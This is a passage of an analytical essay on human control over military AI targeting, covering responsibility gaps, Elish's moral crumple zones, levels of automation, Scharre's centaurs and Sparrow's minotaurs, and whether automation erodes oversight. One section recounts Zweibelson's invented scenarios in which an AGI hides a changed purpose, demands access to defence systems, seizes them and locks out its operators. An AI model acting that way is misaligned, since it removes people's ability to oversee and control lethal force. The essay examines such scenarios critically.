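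Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, although he expected the speed of combat to eventually remove the human from the decision. He also noted that a version of the problem remains when a person makes the final decision but relies on a computer, such as a pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe. The same problem arises in the van example, where the programmers meant no harm, the operator believed the label, and the commander believed that operators were checking. This gap in responsibility arises when each person honestly relies on someone or something else, even if the software has no will of its own.

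The comparison with the ambulance is weaker here because the soldier's mistake is an occasional accident, whereas a procedure that gives operators a label and 20 seconds to decide routinely leaves them honestly ignorant. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects to means of fighting that *typically* leave nobody responsible. By that test, nominal oversight could be worse than an autonomous weapon for which a senior officer has knowingly accepted responsibility in advance.

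However, the reply from negligence is also strongest here, because identifiable people designed the procedure and knew or should have known that operators could not check anything. This makes them morally responsible, but convicting them would be difficult because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) note that concerns about accountability persist even though military AI tools remain under human oversight. They reject strict liability, under which a court could convict without proof of fault. Strict liability would close the accountability gap, but it would do the officer the injustice that Sparrow wanted to avoid. The state may still owe compensation, since Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces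 do. Relatives of those killed could then claim against the state, but this would not establish who was at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for an accident even when the operator had little control over the automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

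One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, the reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve jammed open, so coolant drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

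Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error. The operators had made it worse, but designers had not given them the information they needed, and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging. The presidential commission on the accident recommended better control-room design but still emphasised human failures over equipment problems.

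The operator who approved the strike on the van is in a similar position, because investigators can find the name in the log far more easily than they can find an error in the training data or the official who decided that 20 seconds was enough. This argument applies more to semi-autonomous weapons with a nominal approver than to fully autonomous weapons, which may have no operator nearby to blame. It also suggests a bad reason for an institution to keep nominal approvers, since it may find it useful to have someone to blame. Elish allows that people can create a moral crumple zone by accident or on purpose.

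Three Mile Island was a civilian accident, and the blame came largely from the press. Armed forces may instead protect their operators from blame, which would leave victims with no one held responsible, the gap Sparrow describes. But an operator with limited control can still deserve part of the blame, for example if they could have asked for the drone video and approved forty strikes without ever doing so.

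### Dignity and the decision to kill

The dignity argument would apply even if the software had been right about the van. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who called for meaningful control in 2013, later argued that even a machine more accurate than a person cannot do justice to the gravity of killing, because it is "bloodless and without morality or mortality". In passages that Heller quotes, Heyns says that a human being must "decide afresh" each time force is used, and that letting a machine make that decision may amount to treating a person as an object.

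Peter Asaro, another early critic of autonomous weapons, argued in 2012 that the human decision must also be informed. In his view, people partly settle the values of lives and military objectives when they weigh one against the other, so a programmer has no complete set of values to copy into a machine.

One objection is that a shell does not recognise anyone's humanity either. Heller lists many such weapons and tactics. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area without aiming at anyone in particular. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not see the faces of the people below, who cannot tell whether a human or a machine aimed the bomb. A reply to Sparrow's later article *Robots and Respect* (2016) concludes that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

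Mines are a poor example for the critics, because many people do object to them. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed, and many states agreed to ban them in the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. Shells are a stronger example, though Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025), in a reply to Heller, argue that soldiers who fire at a suspected position without knowing who is there still understand what it means to kill. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon presumably understands this too. The difference is then one of degree, in how close the human decision is to the death in time and place and how specifically it describes the victim. The dignity argument is more convincing as a case for requiring specific decisions than as a case for a sharp line between autonomous weapons and all others.

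If, as the dignity argument holds, every killing requires someone to decide afresh, an operator who clicks "approve" without knowing anything about the people in a targeted van has not met the requirement. If a commander's earlier choice of which kinds of vehicle to attack counted as the real decision, it would justify a fully autonomous weapon just as well. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should therefore reject nominal oversight too, at least for attacks on people. The argument does not apply when a machine shoots down a rocket or destroys an unmanned radar.

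In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV argues from both dignity and responsibility that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. He reasons that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". Leo therefore requires a clear chain of responsibility that leads to a human being, "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal force, and a shared international framework to restrain the arms race and protect civilians. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

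The US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) applies this teaching to weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. The three adjectives also exclude some cases in which a human approves the strike. Control is hardly effective if the operator has no basis for refusing, and it is not self-aware if approving has become a reflex.

Leo also answers the objection about shells by accepting its consequence. He writes that any technology that makes it easier to attack "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict, which is as true of bombers and artillery as of autonomous drones. His position is consistent, but he asks more of armies than most critics of autonomous weapons do. The encyclical is not binding on governments, and its three adjectives do not specify how long an officer should look at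 a target.

### Legal judgment without the evidence

The third argument concerns the rules of precaution and proportionality, which somebody has to apply to each attack. Suppose the software adds a forecast of two civilian deaths to its label for the van. Whether two deaths would be excessive depends on whether the van is used to direct a brigade or to carry a spare radio. The operator would also need to know whether the forecast comes from live video or from an average for that street at that hour. Without this information, the operator can accept the forecast but cannot judge whether the attack would be proportionate.

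The person who approves a strike needs access to the reasons for it, in enough detail to notice if they are bad, but does not have to see all the evidence. Commanders have always relied on their staff, and the legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information reasonably available at the time. But a commander can ask an analyst what she saw and how sure she is, and the analyst has legal duties of her own. A confidence score provides neither safeguard. A better program could show its sources and what it failed to observe, which would meet part of the approver's need for reasons.

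Under the legal argument, nominal approval is therefore not always unlawful. The final click can be a formality without breaking the law if other people have verified the target, weighed the expected harm and kept watch, but it does not make up for it if nobody did that work. The same conditions apply to a fully autonomous weapon, so the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons does not determine whether an attack is lawful.

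In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. In *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Rosa Villar (2026) grants that this red line may have ethical value, but objects that it seems to make the mere presence of an authorising human the central safeguard.

Heller doubts that people judge proportionality well even when they have the evidence. He concedes that machines struggle to estimate military advantage and to decide what is excessive, but many military lawyers have questioned whether soldiers can apply such an ambiguous test either. Civilians may also arrive during the 15 minutes that a cruise missile can take to reach its target. Heller thinks machines could apply the test where there are few civilians, as in an attack on a submarine, or where the target is so valuable that only massive civilian harm would be excessive.

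He also expects greater precision to make proportionality easier to assess. A palm-sized drone that kills one military leader with a few grams of explosive would cause no expected civilian harm. But this assumes that the target has been correctly identified. If the software has misidentified the leader's brother as the leader, a precise strike will still kill the brother.

### Frightened soldiers and idealised machines

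The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 and 2010 that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than real soldiers do under fire, though he did not claim they would be perfect. A robot does not panic or avenge a friend, and because it has no need to shoot first to save itself, it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. Simpson and Müller summarise his position as saying that using robots is justified if it would lead to fewer deaths. Some opponents accept part of this argument. Heyns agreed that autonomous weapons would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and Sparrow later wrote that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using them.

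Heller's 2023 article turns this into a general criticism of arguments that idealise "the human". He takes an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother shouts at her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real, Heller admits, a human is more likely than a machine to understand that this is a game. He then makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, and he makes the children fifteen years old. This soldier may well shoot. Heller says critics compare machines with someone who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear, and that no such person exists in combat.

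Heller makes the same point about human supervisors, who may trust a machine too much, trust it too little after a warning, or lose concentration. He expects supervision to become impossible as machines become faster and operate in swarms. He therefore prefers Cummings's certification, which happens before the battle, when people have time to think.

Schwarz and Renic reply that critics of autonomous weapons do not need to believe that soldiers are good. They argue that the law of war was written for people who are flawed but can understand what it means to kill someone. They accuse Heller of idealising machines instead. One of his figures, 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects, comes from a company that sorts photographs of consumer goods. Another, nearly 95 percent for recognising certain weapons, comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls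 and hotels.

They would rather judge autonomous targeting by what it does in practice. They cite a press report on Project Maven, the American targeting programme, in which a person approves as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a series of "Accept, Accept, Accept".

Schwarz and Renic are right that accuracy in a shopping mall is weak evidence of accuracy against an enemy who hides and sets decoys. Their doubts about computer vision are less likely to hold up, because the technology keeps improving and Heller's claim is about what machines will *eventually* do. Their moral objection does not depend on error rates. Heller acknowledges that an objection of this kind cannot be rebutted, and that one either accepts its premises or rejects them.

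The rate of 80 targets an hour supports Heller's view of human supervisors as much as it supports his critics. Neither side believes that such approvals protect anyone. Heller would move the human decision to an earlier stage, while Schwarz and Renic object to the emphasis on speed that reduced that decision to a click. But Heller's exhausted recruit is a poor model for an officer who approves targets at a headquarters. The officer is not under fire and mainly lacks time and information. An army can provide more of both if it is willing to strike fewer targets.

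## Whether more automation must mean less human control

Striking fewer targets is one way to give an approving officer more time and information. Another may be to automate the work around the decision, so that evidence arrives sooner and the officer can spend longer reviewing it. This works only if people can keep control of a process while machines take over more of it, which the best-known scale of automation seems to rule out.

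### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) divided automation into ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything without help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and tells the person less and less. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

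Levels 5 and 6 correspond roughly to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and Sharkey's five levels for weapons follow the same pattern. On a scale like this, more automation always means less human control.

A homing missile is hard to place on a single scale of automation from 1 to 10. The crew chooses the ship, which suggests level 1, but the missile then flies, searches and strikes by itself, which suggests level 10. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with such cases by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The missile has a low level of automation for choosing an action and a high level for carrying it out. Targeting software such as Maven has a high level for acquiring and analysing information,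 but a lower level for the other two stages if an officer must approve the target and a pilot must drop the bomb.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. They wanted designers to check how it affects people's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it makes them complacent or erodes their skills. An analyst who used to search video for vehicles and now checks what a program has flagged has a different job and can make different mistakes.

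Within each stage, however, the person's share still shrinks as the computer's grows. Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The American Society of Automotive Engineers later used the same kind of scale for its six levels of self-driving cars.

### Critics of the single scale

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected the levels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the board still thought the armed forces should use autonomy "more aggressively", by which it meant automating particular functions within programmed limits. Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously found that definitions of levels had no bearing on the real problems, and it told the department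 to abandon the debate about them. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people and computers may divide each one differently from one minute to the next. On a single drone flight, software may hold the altitude while a person steers the camera and both watch for other aircraft, so no single level describes the drone.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) took up the board's criticism and separated two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. A large team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and his colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite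 error is over-trust, as when an army lets a weapon choose among targets that the weapon cannot reliably tell apart.

The zero-sum framing conflates capability with authority. The rovers show that a machine can gain capability without gaining any authority, because people decide how much authority to delegate. But Bradshaw and colleagues add that people must also be able to observe and understand what a capable machine is doing. An officer with full authority over a program may still be unable to direct it if it does not show what it is doing or why. Automation can also add to the human workload. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, dispute the belief that automation saves staff and training, because operators take on the extra work of monitoring the machine. An army that buys automation to cut staff may therefore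 cut the people it needs to supervise the machines.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaced the single line from human control to automation with a chart. It has computer automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a designer can aim for a high level of both.

| | Low automation | High automation |
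|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Shneiderman's goal for complex and poorly understood tasks |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, defensive weapons |

His example of automation that increases human control is a surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing went too far with automation when it gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that pilots did not know about and were not trained to override. Letting pilots engage reverse thrust in the air would give them too much control, so an interlock prevents it until sensors in the landing gear detect that the aircraft is on the ground.

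The land mine is the chart's most useful example for a discussion of weapons. It contains hardly any automation, yet once soldiers have buried it, nobody controls whom it kills, so keeping a weapon simple does not guarantee human control. But the chart has no units, and Shneiderman doesn't say how to measure control, so a manufacturer could put almost any product in the top right corner. He also accepts the trade-off for some machines, including defensive weapons, which he puts in the bottom right corner because he thinks people have no time to intervene. For these, he relies instead on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring.

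### Scharre's three roles

Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls humans versus machines "a false choice" and asks which parts of the human job a machine could take over. He distinguishes three roles for a person. The essential operator does something without which the weapon would not work properly. The moral agent judges whether the use of force is appropriate. The fail-safe can step in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

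He illustrates them with an incident from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E crews set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One crew launched a bomb at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre, and its weapons officer steered the bomb using an infrared camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

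The officer filled all three roles at once, but the roles can be separated. A satellite-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but the crew could still call off the attack if the bomb had a data link and they could see the target area. Without that view, greater accuracy would probably not have kept the bomb from hitting the church. Scharre thinks machines will often outperform people as essential operators, but that the other two roles may be far harder to automate.

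His model is C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds, and its software marks off a zone around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the engagement. The software tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, while the operator can react to something the designers did not foresee. Since each engagement needs its own authorisation, one error is also less likely to turn into a series.

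Scharre calls this arrangement centaur warfighting, a name that comes from chess and refers to the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, later promoted games in which people and programs played as a team, and for some years such teams beat both people and programs playing alone. Scharre warned that without training and a culture of active participation, a weapon's crew would be in the loop "in name only".

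### Six analysts and one hour

None of these schemes includes the number of decisions a person has to make, which can matter more than the design of the software. Suppose six analysts at a headquarters review targets that a program has proposed. If 60 proposals arrive in an hour and each goes to one analyst, the analysts have 6 minutes per proposal. Retrieving the evidence (the drone video, the intercepts, the list of protected sites) takes 5 minutes, which leaves 1 minute to judge it.

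The headquarters then buys software that cuts retrieval to 1 minute. At 60 proposals an hour, the analysts now have 5 minutes to judge each one. Automating retrieval therefore lets them do more to check each proposal, such as watching more of the video, looking for civilians or asking a colleague.

The time for judging each proposal, in minutes, is 360/n − r, where n is the number of proposals an hour and r is the retrieval time in minutes. The software reduces r, but a commander may then raise n.

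| Retrieval time | Proposals per hour | Minutes per proposal | Minutes left for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 180 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 360 | 1 | 0 |

At 180 proposals, the analysts have 1 minute to judge each target, the same as with the slow software. With more proposals they have less time, and at 360 they can open each file but have no time to think about it. The commander could also cut staff, which would use up the time saved. With two analysts and the original 60 proposals, the analysts would again have 1 minute per target.

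Breaking even does not make the process safe, because if the analysts wrongly approve the same proportion of targets as before, 180 proposals lead to three times as many wrongful approvals as 60. The original minute may also have been too short, in which case oversight was already nominal and now covers more targets. The 45 seconds per target in the press report on Project Maven is less than the fast retrieval alone takes in this example.

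The sums also depend on retrieving and judging being separate. An analyst who searches an hour of video may notice children in a courtyard that a program looking for vehicles would leave out of its summary. Five minutes spent judging a one-sided file could be less useful than one minute spent judging after a thorough search. To add to the analysts' control, the software would have to retrieve evidence against the proposal as well as for it, and the analysts would need to be free to reject it.

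### Minotaurs

The example assumes that people make the judgments and machines do the supporting work. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who described the responsibility gap, expects armies to end up with the reverse. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue that in many future teams the machine will do the thinking and people will do the physical work. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

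They observe that computers have improved at planning and calculation faster than robots have improved at moving through mud or handling awkward objects. In Amazon's warehouses, software selects the items to collect and directs workers to them, and the workers walk, lift and pack. Delivery companies use algorithms to set truck drivers' routes and monitor their driving. Drones have obscured this pattern in war because flying is comparatively easy for machines. On land, soldiers still have to tow a gun into position and load it, but a computer can identify targets and assign them to guns, which makes the soldiers the body of a minotaur and the computer its head.

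Command can pass to a machine without an official decision. Sparrow and Henschke discuss a US Army headset meant to show infantry soldiers tactical information, with AI marking possible threats. The AI officially only assists, but automation bias applies here too, and the system may draw on drones and sensors that the soldier cannot see. A soldier who overrules it could endanger the whole squad, and may even be wrong to do so. Eventually, soldiers could come to treat its advice as orders. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's model centaur, is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it.

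They do not think armies should necessarily resist. Faster identification of targets could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives, and a side with a just cause has good reason to want to win. They take seriously the objection that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to their deaths, but find it hard to state without also condemning human generals. *Conscientious Centaurs* raises the concern that soldiers who become "enmeshed" with machines in such teams may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

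Sparrow and Henschke concede that their contrast is overdrawn and that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. The gun crew may take orders from a computer whose priorities a brigade commander set that morning. The crew has lost discretion, but the commander may have more control over the guns than before, provided the commander understands how the computer applies those priorities. Automation can shift control from one person to another as well as to the machine, and a scale with a single "human" at one end cannot represent this.

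Scharre replied in *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast debate with Sparrow. He gave up the chess example because programs had become so good that a human partner no longer added anything and "just gets in the way". Kasparov had come to compare the human to a shepherd, who picks the right program for a job and leaves it to play. Scharre's remaining defence of the human role is therefore mostly moral. He argues that there may be decisions machines should not make even if they would make them well, and he considers decisions about the use of force the essence of the military profession.

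He also insisted that adopting a technology is a choice. China and the United States use the same facial recognition technology very differently, and armed forces have often been slow to take up inventions that threatened how their members saw themselves. In the same debate, Sparrow agreed that there would be some centaurs, but doubted that armies would be free to choose. If an enemy hands command to machines and it works, or if people merely believe it works, the pressure to follow will be hard to resist. It would also be hard for an army to reverse the decision, since generals who no longer make the decisions will lose the skill.

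This reply is weaker than Scharre's original argument in one respect. Scharre argued in 2016 that keeping a person in the team would make it fight better. If that stops being true, a government has to give up some military effectiveness to keep human judgment, and how much it will give up depends on the enemy. But chess is a poor guide to when a person might stop helping, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a player can't mistake a church for a military target.

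### Speed, jamming and an enemy without human approval

Shells and missiles can arrive faster than people can approve each interception, so the automatic defences that Horowitz and Scharre counted as under human control fire without waiting for approval. In these systems, automation does replace a human decision. Scharre admits that the pressure for speed that leads armies to automate a weapon can also leave its operator too little time to act as a moral agent or fail-safe. This loss matters less when the target is a rocket, because shooting one down raises few moral questions, and commanders can consider those few (mainly about friendly aircraft and falling debris) in advance. Crews are also usually close enough to switch the weapon off by hand.

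The same case is much harder to make for weapons aimed at people. Scharre points out that attackers on foot move so slowly that a defender would lose very little by waiting for human authorisation. Speed varies from one engagement to another, so an army cannot invoke it for all of them just because missiles are fast.

Jamming removes the person in a different way, by cutting the link. Scharre describes three ways to prepare a drone for this:

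- A fail-safe drone attacks only targets that people approved before the link failed, and defends itself only by non-lethal means.
- A fail-dangerous drone attacks the same approved targets, but may also use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- A fail-deadly drone may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Only the fail-deadly drone can hunt for a launcher that appears after the link is lost, so an army that forbids it gives up a real capability. Scharre doubted in 2016 that armies needed this capability for offensive missions. Jamming is rarely total, and a person in a nearby vehicle might still approve targets over a short-range, jam-resistant link. But such links carry little data. If the link can carry a label and a yes or no but not the video, the person in the vehicle is in the same position as the operator who approved the strike on the van.

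Humans can exercise some of their control before launch instead of after it. Deveraux (2026) argues that the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, should define human judgment for the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. A commander who expects jamming can set narrower limits on the weapon in advance. This preserves a good deal of control over an attack on a ship on the open sea, but much less over an attack on a van in a town.

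ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement, points out that autonomy is most valuable when events move fast and communications are lost. Under the same conditions, current AI models are most fragile and operators are most prone to automation bias. An army may therefore have the strongest reason to remove the person when the machine is least reliable.

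The hardest case is an enemy that has already dropped human approval. How much this matters depends on the share of the attack time that human review takes up. If staff need 10 minutes to find a launcher and a missile needs 15 to reach it, a 2-minute review lengthens the attack from 25 minutes to 27, or by 8 percent. Many armies could make up those 2 minutes elsewhere, for instance by moving the missiles closer. But if the launcher drives away after 26 minutes, the review makes the missile arrive too late. And if both sides automate every other step, the review will take up a larger share of the total as those steps get faster, which will increase the pressure to drop it.

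Matching the enemy's speed has its own dangers. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 percent within minutes, at least partly because automated trading programs reacted to each other. Stock exchanges have since introduced rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. As Scharre notes, nobody can halt a war in the same way, so two armies whose weapons react to each other in seconds would have to rely on whatever safeguards they had built into those weapons.

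### Deadlines that commanders can move

Whether automation reduces human control depends largely on whether the commander can delay the decision. With an incoming rocket, the commander cannot, so a person's share of the decision shrinks as the machine's grows. Similarly, if the link to a weapon is lost, only the machine can respond to facts that emerge after launch. A launcher that is about to leave is an intermediate case, because the commander can wait for a better opportunity to strike but risks the launcher firing first.

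The army's own plan sets the deadline for most buildings, depots and other targets that will still be there tomorrow. For these targets, the trade-off exists only if the commander uses all the time that software saves to carry out more strikes or cut staff. With the old software, which took 5 minutes to retrieve the evidence for each target, a commander who wanted the six analysts to spend at least 3 minutes judging each one could send them up to 45 proposals an hour. With the new software, the limit is 90. The army can therefore examine twice as many targets without reducing the time spent judging each one, but beyond 90 an hour it must either find more analysts or cut into the 3 minutes.

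## AI as a rival to human sovereignty, and critics of that picture

In the example of the six analysts, the commander decides whether to use the time that software saves to check targets or to strike more of them. Many recent warnings about AI leave the commander out and present AI as humanity's rival for sovereignty, the final authority to make decisions, including those about war. That picture combines three claims: machines will take decisions from people, people will hand decisions to machines, and companies will take decisions from states. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company could withdraw its software from an army whose officers still approve every strike.

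### Machines that take control

The military theorist Ben Zweibelson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about a decade, and uses the term to mean AI far beyond human ability in all relevant fields. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) compares AGI with nuclear weapons, which cannot adopt a purpose of their own. AGI could change its purpose, hide the change and turn on its operators. Engineers cannot find the source of a faulty decision among a model's billions of parameters the way a car maker can find the broken part that made the brakes fail.

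He illustrates this with two invented stories. In the first, an American AGI asks for access to all defence systems, insisting that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart. It takes control in May 2030. The Chinese system responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. In the second, the United States and its NATO allies switch on an AGI defence network, and the leaders of 27 nations swear that only humans control its major decisions. A week later, the network's operators are locked out.

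In both stories, people connect the machine to the weapons before it takes over. Zweibelson also thinks that a society whose AGI had cured cancer and ended poverty might ask why the AGI should not run everything, and that nations that refused to hand over control would struggle to compete with those that did. His case for machines taking power therefore depends largely on people first giving them some. It also rests on scenarios and other writers' forecasts, which can show how a takeover might happen but not how likely it is.

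### People who hand decisions over

In a statement that the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) published on 12 November, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". In August she and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own. Fortune (2026) noted that their organisations had not confirmed any such use on the battlefield. Spoljaric's warning applies even if no machine seeks power, because it is about states handing over control, and states can decide not to do that.

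Leaders of AI companies argued about a much broader handover in the same month. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

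Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and neither man named Anthropic.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car, on which his view is more complicated. He accused rival executives of repeating phrases about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

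Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to targeting. Finding a launcher in drone video is a task, but deciding how many civilian deaths would be excessive exercises public authority, which is closer to governing. An officer with no time to question a program's casualty forecast has in effect left both the search and the judgment to the program.

People may also give up control because they think they have no choice. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies know that handing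 control to AI is unwanted but have no better plan. He says the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

### Companies that take decisions from states

The November dispute between company leaders was about the power of machines, but the peace organisation PAX is more worried about the power of the companies. Its *When algorithms go to war* warns that technology firms have a growing influence on military operations and are close to political power. Zweibelson adds that states once controlled all major weapons technology, whereas private industry now leads.

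Suppose a supplier updates a targeting program so that it flags vehicles at 70 percent confidence instead of 90. Officers will see more flagged vehicles, including more flagged by mistake, although nobody in the army chose the new threshold. If the army cannot inspect or reverse the update, the supplier has taken over part of the targeting policy.

States can also pressure companies. In Zweibelson's first story, the US government uses emergency powers to seize OpenAI's systems. In reality, the US banned Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

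### Imagery, institutions and alibis

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study how weapons change international norms, argue that science-fiction images of rebelling machines, as in *The Terminator*, hide a gradual loss of control in existing weapons. They describe how armies have added automated functions to weapons such as air defences over decades, leaving operators with less to do and less time to do it. What crews do routinely can become the standard for what is acceptable, without any government announcing that it is giving up control. Definitions of control based on existing practice, such as Horowitz and Scharre's, may then accept practice in which human control has already weakened.

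Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) criticises what he calls the myth of substitution, the assumption that a machine simply takes a person's place. Cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, but they also needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations. Military AI likewise needs institutions that supply data, maintain software and decide what the AI is for. Commercial AI operates within a legal order, with plentiful data and many chances to train, while military AI has to work in war, which is rare, confusing and largely lawless.

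Lindsay's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence project of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel because he thought nobody could write reliable software for a battle against unknown missiles and decoys, or test it realistically beforehand. Programmers usually made military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

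Lindsay therefore expects armies that adopt AI to need more bureaucracy, which may become too complex to manage. He also joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, which now looks wrong about targeting. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Lindsay's emphasis on institutions is better supported. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned in June that armed forces were adopting AI faster than they could do the testing its lawful use depends on, so an army can evidently start using a system before it has built the institutions to control it.

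Other critics think that talk of powerful machines lets people avoid responsibility. Guterres warned in the same speech against letting AI become "a convenient alibi". If a spokesman says that an algorithm chose a house, he leaves out the officials who decided which kinds of target it should look for, how many strikes to carry out each day and how long an officer could spend on each. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, people blame the operator instead of the machine, but in both cases the officials who set the pace of the strikes escape blame.

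Talk of "humanity" losing control also hides differences between people. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), which draws on work in the Global South, predicts that automated force will fall hardest on those least able to build it or resist it. A villager under a drone had no say over the strike even when a human pilot made the decision. Critics should still avoid replacing an all-powerful machine with the idealised human that Heller objects to.

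### Losing a say without a hostile machine

It may not be enough to identify the people who made the decisions, because they may have had little choice. Suppose two hostile armies each decide whether officers must review every target. Each army would most like to skip the review while its enemy keeps it, since it could then strike faster. Its second choice is for both to review, its third is for both to skip, and its last is to be the only one reviewing. If 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, an army ranks them as follows:

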